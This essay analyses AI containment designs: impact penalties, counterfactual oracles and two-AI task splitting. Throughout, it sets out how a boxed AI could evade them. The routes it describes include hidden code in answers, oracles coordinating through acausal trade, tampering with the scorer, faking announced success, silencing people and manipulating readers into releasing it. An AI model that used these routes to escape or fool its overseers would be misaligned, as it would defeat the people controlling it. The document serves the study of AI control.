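They do not explain how to estimate K, and a message's length is a poor guide to its danger. "Yes" takes one bit, but it could be catastrophic if the question is whether to launch missiles. The designers have to judge each answer by what people will do when they hear it. Restricting the AI to a list of answers also doesn't block other routes out of the box, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume are closed. An impact penalty that exempts only the message is meant to close those routes, so the two methods could work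 together.

Armstrong's laser coordinates apply the same idea. A machine can pass them straight to the laser, so there is no reader to persuade. The commenter who warned about pulse lengths wanted to limit the channel to the bits the job needs, so that it couldn't carry other signals. But the attacks that use a dust cloud or a restarted AI need only coordinates, so the permitted range would also have to exclude the coordinates that make those attacks possible.

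### Charging for effects through the channel

Armstrong gave no formula for his idea of a reduced penalty on the channel, but one way to write it is

U = u − μR − λC

Here R covers the AI's influence outside the message, and C is the size of the message's effects compared with a world where nobody receives a message. The weight λ is smaller than μ, and λ = 0 gives the full exemption.

This works when the wanted effect is small. If a shop asks for an advertisement, a modest one might score u = 0.5 with C = 0.01, while one that sets off a national craze might score u = 1 with C = 0.6. The modest one wins for any λ between about 0.85 and 50, so λ doesn't have to be set precisely.

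It fails for the comet. The right coordinates cut the chance of a strike from 98% to 1%, so u = 0.99 and C = 0.97. Suppose another set of coordinates guarantees that the comet won't strike but also releases the AI, so that u = 1 and C = 0.98. The right coordinates score higher than the dangerous ones only if λ is above 1, and higher than sending nothing only if λ is below 1. So no value of λ works, just as no value of μ worked for a momentous task without the exemption.

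The reduced penalty therefore helps most with small tasks, which might not need an exemption. Armstrong describes an AI in a room that a steady stream of paperclips passes through. Because nobody would notice a few more, the AI could add them without using the channel. He also considers reducing the exemption for only some parts of the output. For the comet, designers could fully exempt the coordinates but penalise the effects of any accompanying explanation.

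### Splitting a dangerous answer between AIs

Designers who trust only very short messages might try to combine several of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe designers who consider 5-bit messages safe but need a 10-bit answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe messages, but together they could produce 1,024 combinations, some of which might be dangerous. The factors in the bound multiply in the same way.

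If people can check the first half of the answer on its own, they can reward the oracle that wrote it, shut it down and then run the second oracle. But if they can only check the whole answer, each oracle may supply half of a message that gets both released. A single oracle that answers many questions poses the same risk if it cares about its total reward, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require it to care only about the reward for its next answer.

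This also undermines the suggestion to split an n-bit answer into n one-bit questions, because the answers together still carry n bits.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they output, so that it would have no reason to complete another AI's message. They call this a patch for one problem and would prefer a proof that no other problems remain. They write that patching ends when people run out of reasons to think an idea is unsafe, which doesn't mean the idea is safe.

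## Exempting whatever goes with an announced success

If the penalty covers a low-impact AI's message, any coherent message counts as a large impact because it shows that the AI was turned on. But exempting the message leaves nothing to limit its effects. Armstrong proposed a compromise in *The AI, the best human advisor* in July 2015, and Armstrong and Levinstein included a version of it in their paper. In this proposal, something else writes the advice when the AI is off, and the penalty exempts only the changes that usually come with advice that works.

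### Who answers when the AI is off

In the July post, the AI shares its box with a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, which nobody can yet build. If the AI stays off, the emulation writes the message. Armstrong would run the emulation for three weeks of its own time and tell it to avoid crazy plans. A reader asked why a human mind should count as safe, since a person with enough power might also do terrible things. Armstrong answered that an emulation is unlikely to be able to write a single message that starts a takeover of the universe, so he was relying on its weakness rather than its good intentions.

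Without emulations, designers could use a human volunteer who is willing to die or take amnesia pills afterwards, so that nobody learns who wrote the message. *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, 2015) replaces the volunteer with a chatbot trained on, for example, financial news. The chatbot only has to be a believable alternative author of the message. The comparison is only as safe as this stand-in, and the chatbots of 2015 were too weak to do much harm. A current language model would give better advice, but designers would find it harder to be sure that the advice was harmless.

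Adding the stand-in isn't enough to make the AI useful, because a low-impact AI would then imitate it as closely as it could, including the stand-in's mediocre advice.

### Replacing the message with an announcement

Suppose people want the AI to make them rich. Armstrong and Levinstein have them promise that if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they will announce "the AI's advice was good". Call this announcement A. The penalty then takes A as given on both sides, where the output-channel exemption took the message O as given:

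R = the maximum, over all w, of |P(V(w) | X, A) − P(V(w) | ¬X, A)|

The baseline is now the set of worlds where the AI stayed off, the stand-in gave advice, the advice happened to work and people announced it. To avoid a penalty, the AI's successes have to resemble the successes in those worlds.

This covers a danger that the output-channel exemption leaves open. If the AI sends advice that makes people rich but also contains hidden code that releases the AI, exempting the message would exempt the release too. With the AI off, A could still come about if a chatbot's stock tips happened to work, but that would almost never release a superintelligent AI. Given A, the release is therefore much more common with the AI on than off, so R is large.

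The announcement is also much more likely to happen by luck than a particular message is. If an adviser gets lucky once in a thousand attempts, luck is enough to explain the success, without a stranger cause such as the cosmic ray that Armstrong had to rule out for messages typed by the gas.

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example with a list of a thousand stocks. The AI names one, or a random selector does if the AI is off (¬X), and A is the announcement that the named stock outperformed all the others. Whatever the market does, P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes A 900 times as likely, and the penalty ignores this increase. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a result that people could have reached anyway.

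The formula works less well if the AI is a mediocre forecaster. Suppose the AI's favourite stock has a 2% chance of doing best, twenty times the chance of a random pick. If the AI names it and people announce success, that stock must have won. If a random selector had picked the winner, the AI's favourite would be that winner only 2% of the time. If the list of variables shows which stock won, R is 0.98, even though the AI only gave an honest tip. An AI that was 95% sure would get 0.05. Designers could remove the variables that reveal the winner, but part of the market would then go unmonitored.

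### What the message may contain

Armstrong concludes in *The AI, the best human advisor* that the message "cannot contain secret code", because the AI has to write something the emulation had at least a 0.01% chance of writing. But any exact page of text is far less likely than that to come from a given person, so the condition can only apply to a general kind of advice. R also compares the resulting worlds, not the texts, so hidden code that affected none of the listed variables would add nothing to R.

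Paul Christiano, replying to Armstrong, suggested comparing the texts directly. In a few per cent of cases, chosen at random, the designers would run a test instead of using the AI's answer:

- They leave the AI off, or run it and shred its answer. The AI loses score if a hypothetical observer could tell these two cases apart, which penalises side effects.
- They have a person answer the same question and show an evaluator either the AI's answer or the person's, then shred both. The AI loses score if the evaluator could tell whose answer it was.

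This kind of comparison doesn't require anyone to sit in a box or die, and the answers don't have to come from a list. But A was introduced to be better than the person, and an AI that must be indistinguishable from the person has no room to be better. Christiano was also not optimistic about using this kind of comparison to prevent side effects.

Armstrong's last variation limits the text more simply. Internet users submit answers and the AI picks the best one, or a random selector picks one if the AI is off. The AI writes nothing itself, but it could still pick a harmful answer that someone else wrote.

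### Why the announcement can be crude

A is only loosely connected to what people want. An AI with the goal of making A happen could forge the announcement or threaten people until they made it, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that giving an AI this goal would be very dangerous. They use A only to select among worlds without the AI. In those worlds nobody is using superintelligence to fake A, so people who announce that they got rich usually did. The penalty keeps the AI's worlds close to these, and the designers never have to define "rich".

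The argument depends on "usually". Even without an AI, some announcements would be false because of an accounting error, a fraud or a prank. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose that with the AI off, the advice really works once in 1,000 attempts and people falsely announce success once in 10,000. Then the share of false announcements is

(1/10,000) / (1/1,000 + 1/10,000) = 1/11, or about 9%

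An AI that made people rich in 91% of the worlds with A and caused a false announcement in the other 9% would match the baseline and incur no penalty. If the chance of real success is one in a million, the share of false announcements rises to about 99%.

The table shows what this does to R when the only variable is whether people really got rich.

| Chance of real success, AI off | False share of announcements, AI off | R if the AI's successes are all real | R if they are all fake |
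|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

For the hardest goal, the penalty favours faking success, but the fake would still have to resemble an ordinary false announcement. If false announcements normally come from accounting errors, an AI that seized the bank's computers would stand out on other variables, while one that arranged a convincing accounting error would not.

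Armstrong suggests in *The AI, the best human advisor* that designers use only goals with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, because odd events dominate at smaller probabilities. In the table, real and false announcements are equally common at that chance, but only because the example puts false announcements at 1 in 10,000. If false announcements were ten times as common, the goal would have to be ten times as likely for the two to be equal. The AI also makes its own estimates of these probabilities. If the designers think false announcements happen once in 10,000 attempts and the AI thinks they happen once in 1,000, the AI will treat it as normal for half the announcements of the easiest goal in the table to be false. Armstrong expects the scheme to work if the AI and its hypothetical examiner agree about the chances, and leaves the case where they disagree for later.

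Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about selecting for apparent success. They treat a measured score as the true value plus an independent error, and consider only cases where the score is above some threshold. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to what it would be with no selection. If extreme errors become rare fast enough, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. They add that errors in practice do not seem to be independent of the true value. The result fits the advice example, where someone who reports a tenfold gain in a year may well have made one, but someone who reports a millionfold gain probably has the number wrong.

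Some very unlikely successes are real but come from a dangerous source. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines the related idea of asking a predictive model what the world would look like given some desirable output, and warns that the model may predict another AI system's output without anyone realising. Similarly, if A announces a cure for every cancer within a year, the most likely way for that to happen without this AI may be that a different powerful AI produced the cure. The baseline would then contain a powerful AI, and R would miss much of what this AI did.

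### Why modest goals are safer

The bound on an exempt message has a counterpart here. Let E be an outcome people fear, such as the AI's release, and assume that the penalty works perfectly, so that the worlds with A are alike whether the AI was on or off. Then

P(E and A | X) ≤ P(E | X, A) = P(E | ¬X, A) ≤ P(E | ¬X) / P(A | ¬X)

The last step holds because E and A cannot happen together more often than E happens at all. If P(A | ¬X) is 1/1000, the AI can bring about E along with an announced success at most 1,000 times as often as E would happen without the AI. Unlike the bound on an exempt message, this one does not depend on the message's length.

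Suppose E has a one-in-a-billion chance with the AI off. The ceiling is then one in a million for the thousand-stock question, and one in a thousand for a goal that people would reach once in a million attempts. For a goal they would reach once in a billion attempts, there is no ceiling. One reader hoped to ask such an adviser for a better approach to building a friendly AI, but the bound gives the least protection for goals of that sort.

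Quantilizers, a kind of agent proposed by Jessica Taylor, have a similar guarantee. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in some ordinary distribution, such as what people tend to do, and picks at random from the best few per cent. If it picks from the top 1%, its expected harm is at most 100 times that of the ordinary distribution. This guarantee weakens when the choice is repeated, as does the one for announcements. If investors follow the AI's stock tip three years running, the guarantee allows a factor of 1,000 each time, or a billion in total.

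Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three small simulations where the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did better than score-maximising agents in all three, but they clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations only in one, a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. This is limited evidence that choosing the best of ordinary behaviour is safer than unrestricted optimisation, and weaker evidence that it is much more useful than ordinary behaviour.

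The bound also allows harms that tend to accompany success. A reader of *The AI, the best human advisor* pointed out that the best human advice might cause a market crash or a civil war and set the client up to profit from it. Suppose, for illustration, that markets crash in 2% of years, and that a chatbot's advice multiplies a fortune by ten in one of every 50 crash years but only one of every 2,000 ordinary years. Then about 45% of the chatbot's successes fall in crash years. An AI whose advice caused a crash in 45% of the worlds where it succeeded would incur no penalty, although crashes would be more than twenty times as common as usual. Armstrong himself warns that a goal with a large impact gives the AI more room to hide its own impact within the goal's impact.

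### When nobody announces anything

A penalty that takes the announcement A as given ignores every world without an announcement. Suppose an AI's plan has a 1% chance of modest success, followed by an announcement, and a 99% chance of taking over the world and leaving nobody to make one. The penalty R for this plan would be 0. If the AI's goal u rewards money in an account and not the announcement, the AI might prefer this plan, and it would have a reason to silence people whenever its impact was large.

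So the worlds without A need their own comparison. Their baseline is the worlds where the stand-in's advice failed and life went on as usual. But adding the two comparisons with equal weight does not work. Suppose a well-behaved AI fails only when a war closes the stock exchange, which happens once in a thousand years. Then every world where it fails contains a war, compared with about 0.1% of the worlds where the random selector fails. The second comparison gives almost 1, about the same as for the takeover.

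Weighting each comparison by how often it applies separates the two plans:

R = P(A | X) × R(with A) + P(¬A | X) × R(without A)

The well-behaved AI now gets about 0.001, and the AI that usually takes over gets about 0.99. But an AI that took over the world only when its advice failed, once in a thousand attempts, would get about 0.001, the same as the AI whose only failure was a war.

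## Scoring an answer only when nobody reads it

An AI has a motive to influence its readers whenever their actions can raise its score. The exemptions for a message and for an announced success leave that motive in place and are meant to limit how the AI can act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the motive with a counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when a rare random event, which they call an erasure, has deleted its answer before anyone could read it.

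The design is meant to prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as a share price forecast that comes true because investors believe it. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make such predictions because, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains, it can raise its score by making the world more predictable.

### The score

People ask the oracle about F, something they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle writes an answer, o. A random device then deletes the answer with a small probability ε, say 1%.

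If the answer survives, the designers give the oracle a score of zero and shut it down before anyone reads the answer. If the device deletes the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits until F is known, and scores the answer's accuracy with S(F, o). S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle does best on average by answering with the expected value of F. One such rule is 1 − (F − o)², which falls as the answer o gets further from F.

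The oracle's expected score is then

ε × (expected S(F, o) given an erasure) + (1 − ε) × 0

The second term covers the cases where people read the answer, and it is zero whatever they do in response, including letting the oracle out. The first term covers the cases where nobody reads the answer, so F does not depend on the answer. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given an erasure. The factor ε shrinks every answer's score equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

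*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram showing the actual world beside a counterfactual one in which nobody reads the answer. The score depends only on the counterfactual world, so no causal path leads to it from the actual world, and the oracle has no incentive to change the actual world.

### A forecast that starts a bank run

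Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors ignore any forecast below 20%. If the forecast is 20% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 99% of the time. Let F be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and let ε be 1%.

| Forecast | Chance of failure if people read it | Score of an ordinary oracle | Score after an erasure | Expected score of a counterfactual oracle |
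|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.0095 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.990 | 0.069 | 0.0007 |

The ordinary oracle scores better by destroying the bank, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than an unlikely one. The counterfactual oracle is scored only after an erasure, when the bank fails 5% of the time whatever the forecast was, so it scores better by forecasting 5%.

The design also helps with warnings. Suppose a dam will probably burst unless someone repairs it. An ordinary oracle that warns the engineers gets a lower score if they repair the dam, because the burst it predicted doesn't happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* calls such warnings self-negating prophecies. A counterfactual oracle can give them without lowering its score, because it forecasts what would happen if nobody read the warning.

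Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. With one, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased. Its squared error fell to zero in those rounds but not on published forecasts, where the experiment's formula implies it should settle at about 19 if every company comes up equally often.

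An ordinary oracle could remove this error by forecasting 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which would be correct if nobody read it, so its readers have to work out for themselves how their reaction will change the result. The experiment confirms that the training method finds the value for an unread forecast, but it provides little evidence about safety, because the network could only output a number and had no way to escape.

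### An impact penalty for the unread case

After an erasure, the oracle does have a reason to change the world. Its score now depends on F matching its answer, so if its box leaks, it could forecast that a company will earn nothing and then sabotage the company. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the box does not leak. An impact penalty could cover the case where it does. They don't combine the two, but the list-of-variables penalty adapts easily:

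R = the maximum, over all w, of |P(V(w) | X, erasure) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

The first probability is for worlds where the AI ran and the device deleted its answer, and the second is for worlds where the AI never came on. No message reaches anyone in either case, so any difference between the two probabilities must come from a back channel. In the comet example, an AI that writes the coordinates and stays in its box gets R = 0, because the comet strikes 98% of the time in both cases. An AI that escapes and stops the comet itself gets R = 0.98.

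Scoring an answer only when nobody reads it is simpler than taking the message as given. Nothing has to type the same message by chance while the AI is off, so the designers don't need to rule out cosmic rays or steered gas. An erasure with a 1% chance is an ordinary event, however long the message is.

The penalty exempts everything that follows when people do read the answer, including any harm. The scoring rule, not the exemption, has to make this acceptable. If the designers combined this R with an ordinary goal such as saving the Earth, the AI could again hide anything it liked in the coordinates. If the goal also counts only after an erasure, the expected score is

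ε × (expected S(F, o) given an erasure − μR)

and hidden content earns nothing.

Using the erased world as the baseline penalises a message's effects, whereas using it on the AI's side of the comparison exempts them. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an AI sends the source code of a second AI through a wire on which a random event occasionally deletes it. The penalty compares worlds where the code got through with a baseline where it was deleted, so it counts everything the second AI does.

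### Questions that have an answer without the oracle

The automatic system has to find out the truth in a world where nobody used the answer. Share prices are suitable because they are published anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people ask whether a medical treatment works, they must still test the treatment after an erasure, or the score will mean nothing. For the comet, people would have to ask where it will be at a given moment, which a telescope can check. They couldn't ask which coordinates will save the Earth, because nobody would test those after an erasure.

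*Contest*, a 2019 post by Armstrong, offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. His own example concerns funding for AI safety projects. People commit in advance that, if an erasure occurs, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat any other. The answer is useful whenever it isn't erased, but each erasure costs a year's funding for two arbitrary teams.

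According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries asked the oracle what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. One entry asked for the best posts that would appear on a research forum during some future period. After an erasure, the forum's members would write their posts as usual, and a program would compare them with the oracle's version. Such answers are much richer than a number, but only as safe as what people would have written. A critic asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the posts to manipulate readers, and the entrant suggested a private forum inside a trusted team.

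### Complete and unpredictable erasure

If anyone sees a deleted answer, or can infer it, F depends on the answer again. Even if the answer is completely erased, people can notice that none came, so its absence must also be unremarkable. Suppose the bank's depositors are used to a reassuring forecast every month. An unexplained missing forecast might frighten them and raise the chance of failure from 5% to 30%. The oracle would then learn to forecast 30%, because that is the chance of failure after an erasure, and publishing that forecast would start a run.

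The oracle must also be unable to predict or influence the erasure. If it could predict the erasure, it could answer accurately when it would be scored and write anything the rest of the time. Paul Christiano proposed a closely related scheme, and *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats the two as the same idea. In machine-learning terms, an erasure means that the system has picked that question for training. Because the system picks after the oracle has answered, the training questions do not differ systematically from the ones whose answers people read, and an oracle that answers well on one set should answer well on the other.

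Under the rule 1 − (F − o)², an accurate answer to the bank question earns about 0.95 after an erasure and zero otherwise, so the oracle would prefer to have its answer erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention the rule −(F − o)², whose best possible score is zero, and an oracle with that rule would prefer to have people read its answer. Neither preference matters as long as the oracle can't affect the random device.

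The scoring system is similarly vulnerable. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, worried that the trained oracle would still search for ways to cause harm. It might get a perfect score by tampering with the machine that computes it. The reply was to store the answer untouched and score it by a simple measure of its distance from the outcome, which lowers the risk by leaving little to attack. But the discussion also raised the case of an oracle that breaks out and changes the outcome itself, which simple scoring does not prevent. The impact penalty that applies when nobody reads the answer targets this case, but it works only if it can detect the breakout.

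### How often to delete

Each erasure deprives people of an answer. With ε at 1%, one warning in a hundred never arrives, and if that warning was about a comet, the Earth would be lost. Lowering ε makes erasures rarer but also slows learning, because the oracle learns only from erasures. An oracle that answers one question a day with ε at one in a thousand would get feedback about once every 2.7 years. Armstrong and O'Rourke let designers ask many questions in the same round and add up the scores, which yields more feedback from each erasure.

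Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid people from asking a second oracle after an erasure, however tempting that is when the lost answer was important. Suppose the first oracle must forecast where the comet will be on a certain day. If it predicts that people will consult a second oracle after an erasure, it will also predict that they will read the second answer and vaporise the comet, so its best forecast is that there will be no comet to find. People would receive that useless forecast in the 99% of cases where the first answer survives. *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle* points out that anyone who plans to ask a fixed number of times could have chosen a lower ε instead. Two oracles with ε at 1% would both have their answers erased once in 10,000 times. A single oracle with ε at one in 10,000 loses its answer equally often, without spoiling the forecast.

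*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes erasing answers only in the planning world, the model that the oracle uses to choose its answer, so real answers always reach their readers. The drawback is that nobody can check the model's forecasts against a real case of an unread answer, so the method depends on the model being right about a situation that never occurs.

A small ε also weakens the oracle's reason to be honest. Suppose it has a slight motive besides its score, which training could leave behind by accident. Adding manipulative wording to an answer might reduce its accuracy by 0.001. With ε at 1%, the expected loss is only 0.00001, so any outside motive worth more than that would outweigh it. The scoring rule removes one reason to manipulate readers but gives almost no protection against others. One commenter on *Contest* called the forum proposal "incredibly dangerous if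 the Oracle has any ulterior motives whatsoever", and the arithmetic supports that concern.

One possible outside motive is concern for later rounds, since an oracle that wanted its successors to score well might try to escape on their behalf. Participants in the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning* disagreed about whether training would produce an oracle that cares only about the present question. Common methods adjust the system using its error on one question at a time, which gives no reward for helping later versions. A method that keeps whichever systems do well over many rounds would reward such help. Some participants thought that a system might come to care about later rounds even under the common methods, because an agent that ignores everything after an arbitrary cut-off may be a less natural result of training.

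### Harm that nobody sought

An honest answer can still cause a disaster. Suppose the bank has a 25% chance of failing if nobody says anything. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 25%, which is correct if nobody reads the forecast. Depositors then read it and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The oracle didn't aim at this and gained nothing from it. The impact penalty doesn't count the failure either, since it covers only what happens after an erasure. A few careful readers could decide not to publish the forecast, but the design leaves that decision entirely to them.

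Training cannot correct the problem, because an answer's effect on its readers never enters the score, whether that effect is good or bad. The random pick ensures that the questions in training resemble the questions in use, but people read the answers only in use.

Commenters on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* were more worried about the start of training, when the oracle knows nothing and answers almost at random, and people read 99% of its answers. It might by chance write a message that persuades them to release it. Others replied that this is very unlikely because nothing pushes the oracle towards such a message. That reply is convincing for an oracle that starts out producing gibberish, but less so for one built from a current language model, which can write persuasively before this kind of training begins.

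A practical problem also came up in the same discussion. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle a score of zero whenever people read its answer. A learning program that treats these zeros as scores for bad answers will receive 99 misleading scores for every real one. Skipping learning in those rounds avoids this, as does training the oracle on past questions before anyone relies on it.

### Several oracles at once

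The proof that the answer doesn't affect F covers only one oracle. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning* imagined several groups, each with its own stock market oracle and its own random device. When one oracle's answer disappears, people still read the other oracles' answers.

The 26-company formula shows how much damage this does. Take the company that earns 6 when nobody forecasts anything, and let two oracles forecast its profit, each with its own 1% chance of erasure. After one oracle's erasure, the other's forecast is public 99% of the time, and the profit is then 4.2 plus 60% of that forecast. If both oracles give the same forecast a, the best value satisfies

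a = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6a) + 0.01 × 6

which gives a ≈ 10.4. A single counterfactual oracle would forecast 6, and an ordinary oracle would forecast 10.5. Two counterfactual oracles therefore bring back nearly all of the self-fulfilling effect, even though neither tries to influence anyone. If one random device erased both answers together, they would go back to forecasting 6. But that requires everyone who runs such an oracle to share a device.

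Armstrong describes a deliberate version in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Each oracle hides the design of a new AI in its answer, and that AI would give the other oracle the highest possible score. They could put the design in the least significant digits, where it would barely reduce accuracy. When the first oracle's answer goes unread, people read the second's and build the AI that rewards the first, and vice versa. Low-bandwidth oracles could do the same, though it would take more of them.

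Whether they would do this depends on how they reason. If both oracles consider only the consequences of their own answers, neither gains anything by including the design, since each answer helps only the other oracle. They could cooperate if they treated their choices as linked, as two copies of one program might, so that each could count on the other. Philosophers use the term "acausal trade" for such an exchange between agents that cannot communicate. But one oracle that is willing to trade can be enough if the other can predict what it will do. Suppose the second oracle commits to hiding a design in its answer. When the first oracle's answer disappears, people build that AI, which can arrange events so that the first oracle scores best if it hid a design too. Knowing this, the first oracle will hide one even if it considers only the consequences of its own answer. Armstrong says that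 oracles will not automatically behave this way, and that it depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the precautions around them. *A note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* notes more generally that results on the safe use of oracles still hold within their own assumptions but "fall apart" once acausal trade is possible.

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that no such reasoning is necessary. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself but with the other oracle. If the share prices encode a hostile AI, that AI will take over farming and make the crop yields encode it too, and the same holds in reverse. Both forecasts would be accurate, and neither oracle would have chosen anything. The commenter suggested that each oracle should assume its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever it runs,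 including inside the other oracle's predictions. The other oracle would then have no partner in the simulation. This requires an oracle to recognise every process that is working out its answer, and the commenter admitted that such processes might be hard to define formally.

Oracles that run one after another have a related weakness. A contestant in *Contest* proposed that people commit, if an answer is erased, to spend the next week watching the news and then write the most useful message they can to their earlier selves. The oracle predicts that message. People could relay messages from further ahead by having each week's message quote the next oracle's answer. But the contestant warned that a hostile AI that arose decades later, in a world where the answers had been erased, could write its own message and have the chain carry it back to the present. The discussion's fix is to stop using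 oracles after every erasure for as long as the forecast covers. Insurance against erasures, which are rare, could compensate the clients. A hostile AI that arises within the week could still write the message itself, if it is willing to give up something in its own world to gain power in one where the erasure never happened.

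## Splitting a high-impact task between two low-impact AIs

Armstrong thought that exempting an output channel "feels like cheating". In *High impact from low impact* (2015), he looked for a way to get a large effect from AIs whose impact penalties cover everything they do, including their messages. He proposed splitting the job between two AIs so that each half is useless without the other.

### One coordinate each

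Armstrong and Levinstein call the two AIs Alice and Bob. In the asteroid task, the laser needs the right x- and y-coordinates. Alice works out x and Bob works out y. X is now the event that Alice is turned on, and Y is the event that Bob is turned on.

Alice's designers make its score depend only on worlds where Bob is off. With the list of variables V(w), Alice's penalty is

R = the maximum, over all w, of |P(V(w) | X, ¬Y) − P(V(w) | ¬X, ¬Y)|

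In those worlds nobody supplies the right y-coordinate, so the laser misses no matter what Alice does. Giving the right x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing, and Alice's goal u rewards it, so Alice gives it. Bob gives the right y-coordinate for the same reason. In the actual world both AIs are almost certainly on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

Suppose each coordinate is 10 bits long and random noise replaces the output of an AI that is off. As in the comet example, the comet has a 98% chance of striking if the laser misses and a 1% chance if it hits. If Bob is off and Alice gives the right x-coordinate, the laser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting, so Alice's R is about 0.001. Together the two AIs cut the chance of a strike by 0.97, and neither is penalized for that reduction.

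Unlike the exempt channel, this scheme still applies the penalty to the content of each message. If the x-coordinate contained hidden code that let Alice escape, the code would also work in worlds without Bob, so R would rise. The penalty misses only harm that needs both coordinates, such as aiming the laser so that it wraps the Earth in dust. Neither AI has an obvious reason to try this, because neither scores anything in worlds where both coordinates arrive.

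Few tasks divide as neatly as a pair of coordinates, but designers can sometimes split a task themselves. Suppose they want the answer to a yes/no question Q. They pick a second question H that doesn't matter, that people can't answer, and that is equally likely to be yes or no, such as whether a certain enormous number has an odd number of prime factors. Alice reports whether Q and H have the same answer, and Bob reports the answer to H. Neither report alone reveals anything about Q, but the designers can work out the answer to Q from both.

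### The probabilities the scheme needs

As with a single AI, the designers can make ¬X and ¬Y as rare as they like. If each AI fails to start once in a thousand attempts, both start 99.8% of the time.

The failures also have to be random and independent. If Bob stayed off only when a war had cut the power, Alice would plan for a war. If every fault that stopped one AI also stopped the other, there would be no possible world with Alice on and Bob off, and R would be undefined.

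A commenter on *High impact from low impact* pointed out that Alice must give some chance to people finding the y-coordinate another way, so the half Alice doesn't provide has to be hard to guess and hard to get elsewhere. If the laser can fire 100 times before the asteroid arrives, people with the right x-coordinate can try 100 values of y, and Alice's R rises to about 0.09. If it can fire 1,024 times, they are sure to hit, and Alice's R is 0.97, as high as if Alice had done the whole job.

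The same commenter thought it would be simpler to ask Alice for the x-coordinate and never mention Bob. That works only while Alice doesn't suspect that someone else has y.

### Ignoring Bob without being deceived

Other commenters objected that the scheme is an attempt to outsmart an AI, which would presumably see through it. One worried that an AI afraid of being tricked into having a large impact might kill everyone to prevent that.

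Armstrong replied that nobody has to lie to Alice. *Utility vs Probability* shows that changing an AI's scores can have the same effect on its choices as changing its beliefs. For example, doubling the scores in every world where an event happens works like doubling the odds of that event. If the designers give Alice the same fixed score in every world where Bob is on, she can be 99.9% sure that Bob is on and still choose exactly as if he were off. A counterfactual oracle likewise gets a fixed score whenever people read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief". They compare it to a bet on a coin where the agent's reward is fixed if the coin lands heads. The agent will bet on tails at any odds, however likely it thinks heads is.

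Like the oracle with its erasures, Alice must have no influence over Y, since it might otherwise gain by sabotaging Bob.

One commenter then asked why two coordinates were needed if designers can make an AI disregard whatever they like. Armstrong answered that "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact" is hard to define, while reduced impact and false belief are easier to define and can be combined. Another reason is that a single AI that disregards every world where people receive its message is a counterfactual oracle, and its penalty can't cover the message's effects. Alice's message still arrives when Bob is off, so the penalty includes its effects.

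### Effects that the asteroid would wipe out

Alice's impact is judged mostly on worlds where the asteroid hits. A commenter on *High impact from low impact* imagined Alice running a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and selling only to people who wouldn't withdraw their money before the asteroid arrived. If Bob is off, the asteroid would almost always hit before the losses came due, but if Bob is on, the Earth survives and Alice still owes the money.

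How bad this is depends on how likely the strike is when Bob is off. If the chance is 98%, effects that appear only afterwards can shift a probability by at most about 0.02. That is still about twenty times the penalty for giving the right coordinate, so a large enough μ would deter Alice. But if the strike were certain, the later effects would add nothing to R, and no μ would deter her. The scheme is safer for tasks whose failure would leave most of the world intact, but it is also least needed for those tasks.

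### Robots that can see each other

So far Alice and Bob only send numbers. Armstrong and Levinstein say the scheme fails if the two AIs are robots that move around and can each see that the other is on. Each robot then has to act as if the other were off, even while watching it work, and has to find some complicated explanation for what it sees. The researchers expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

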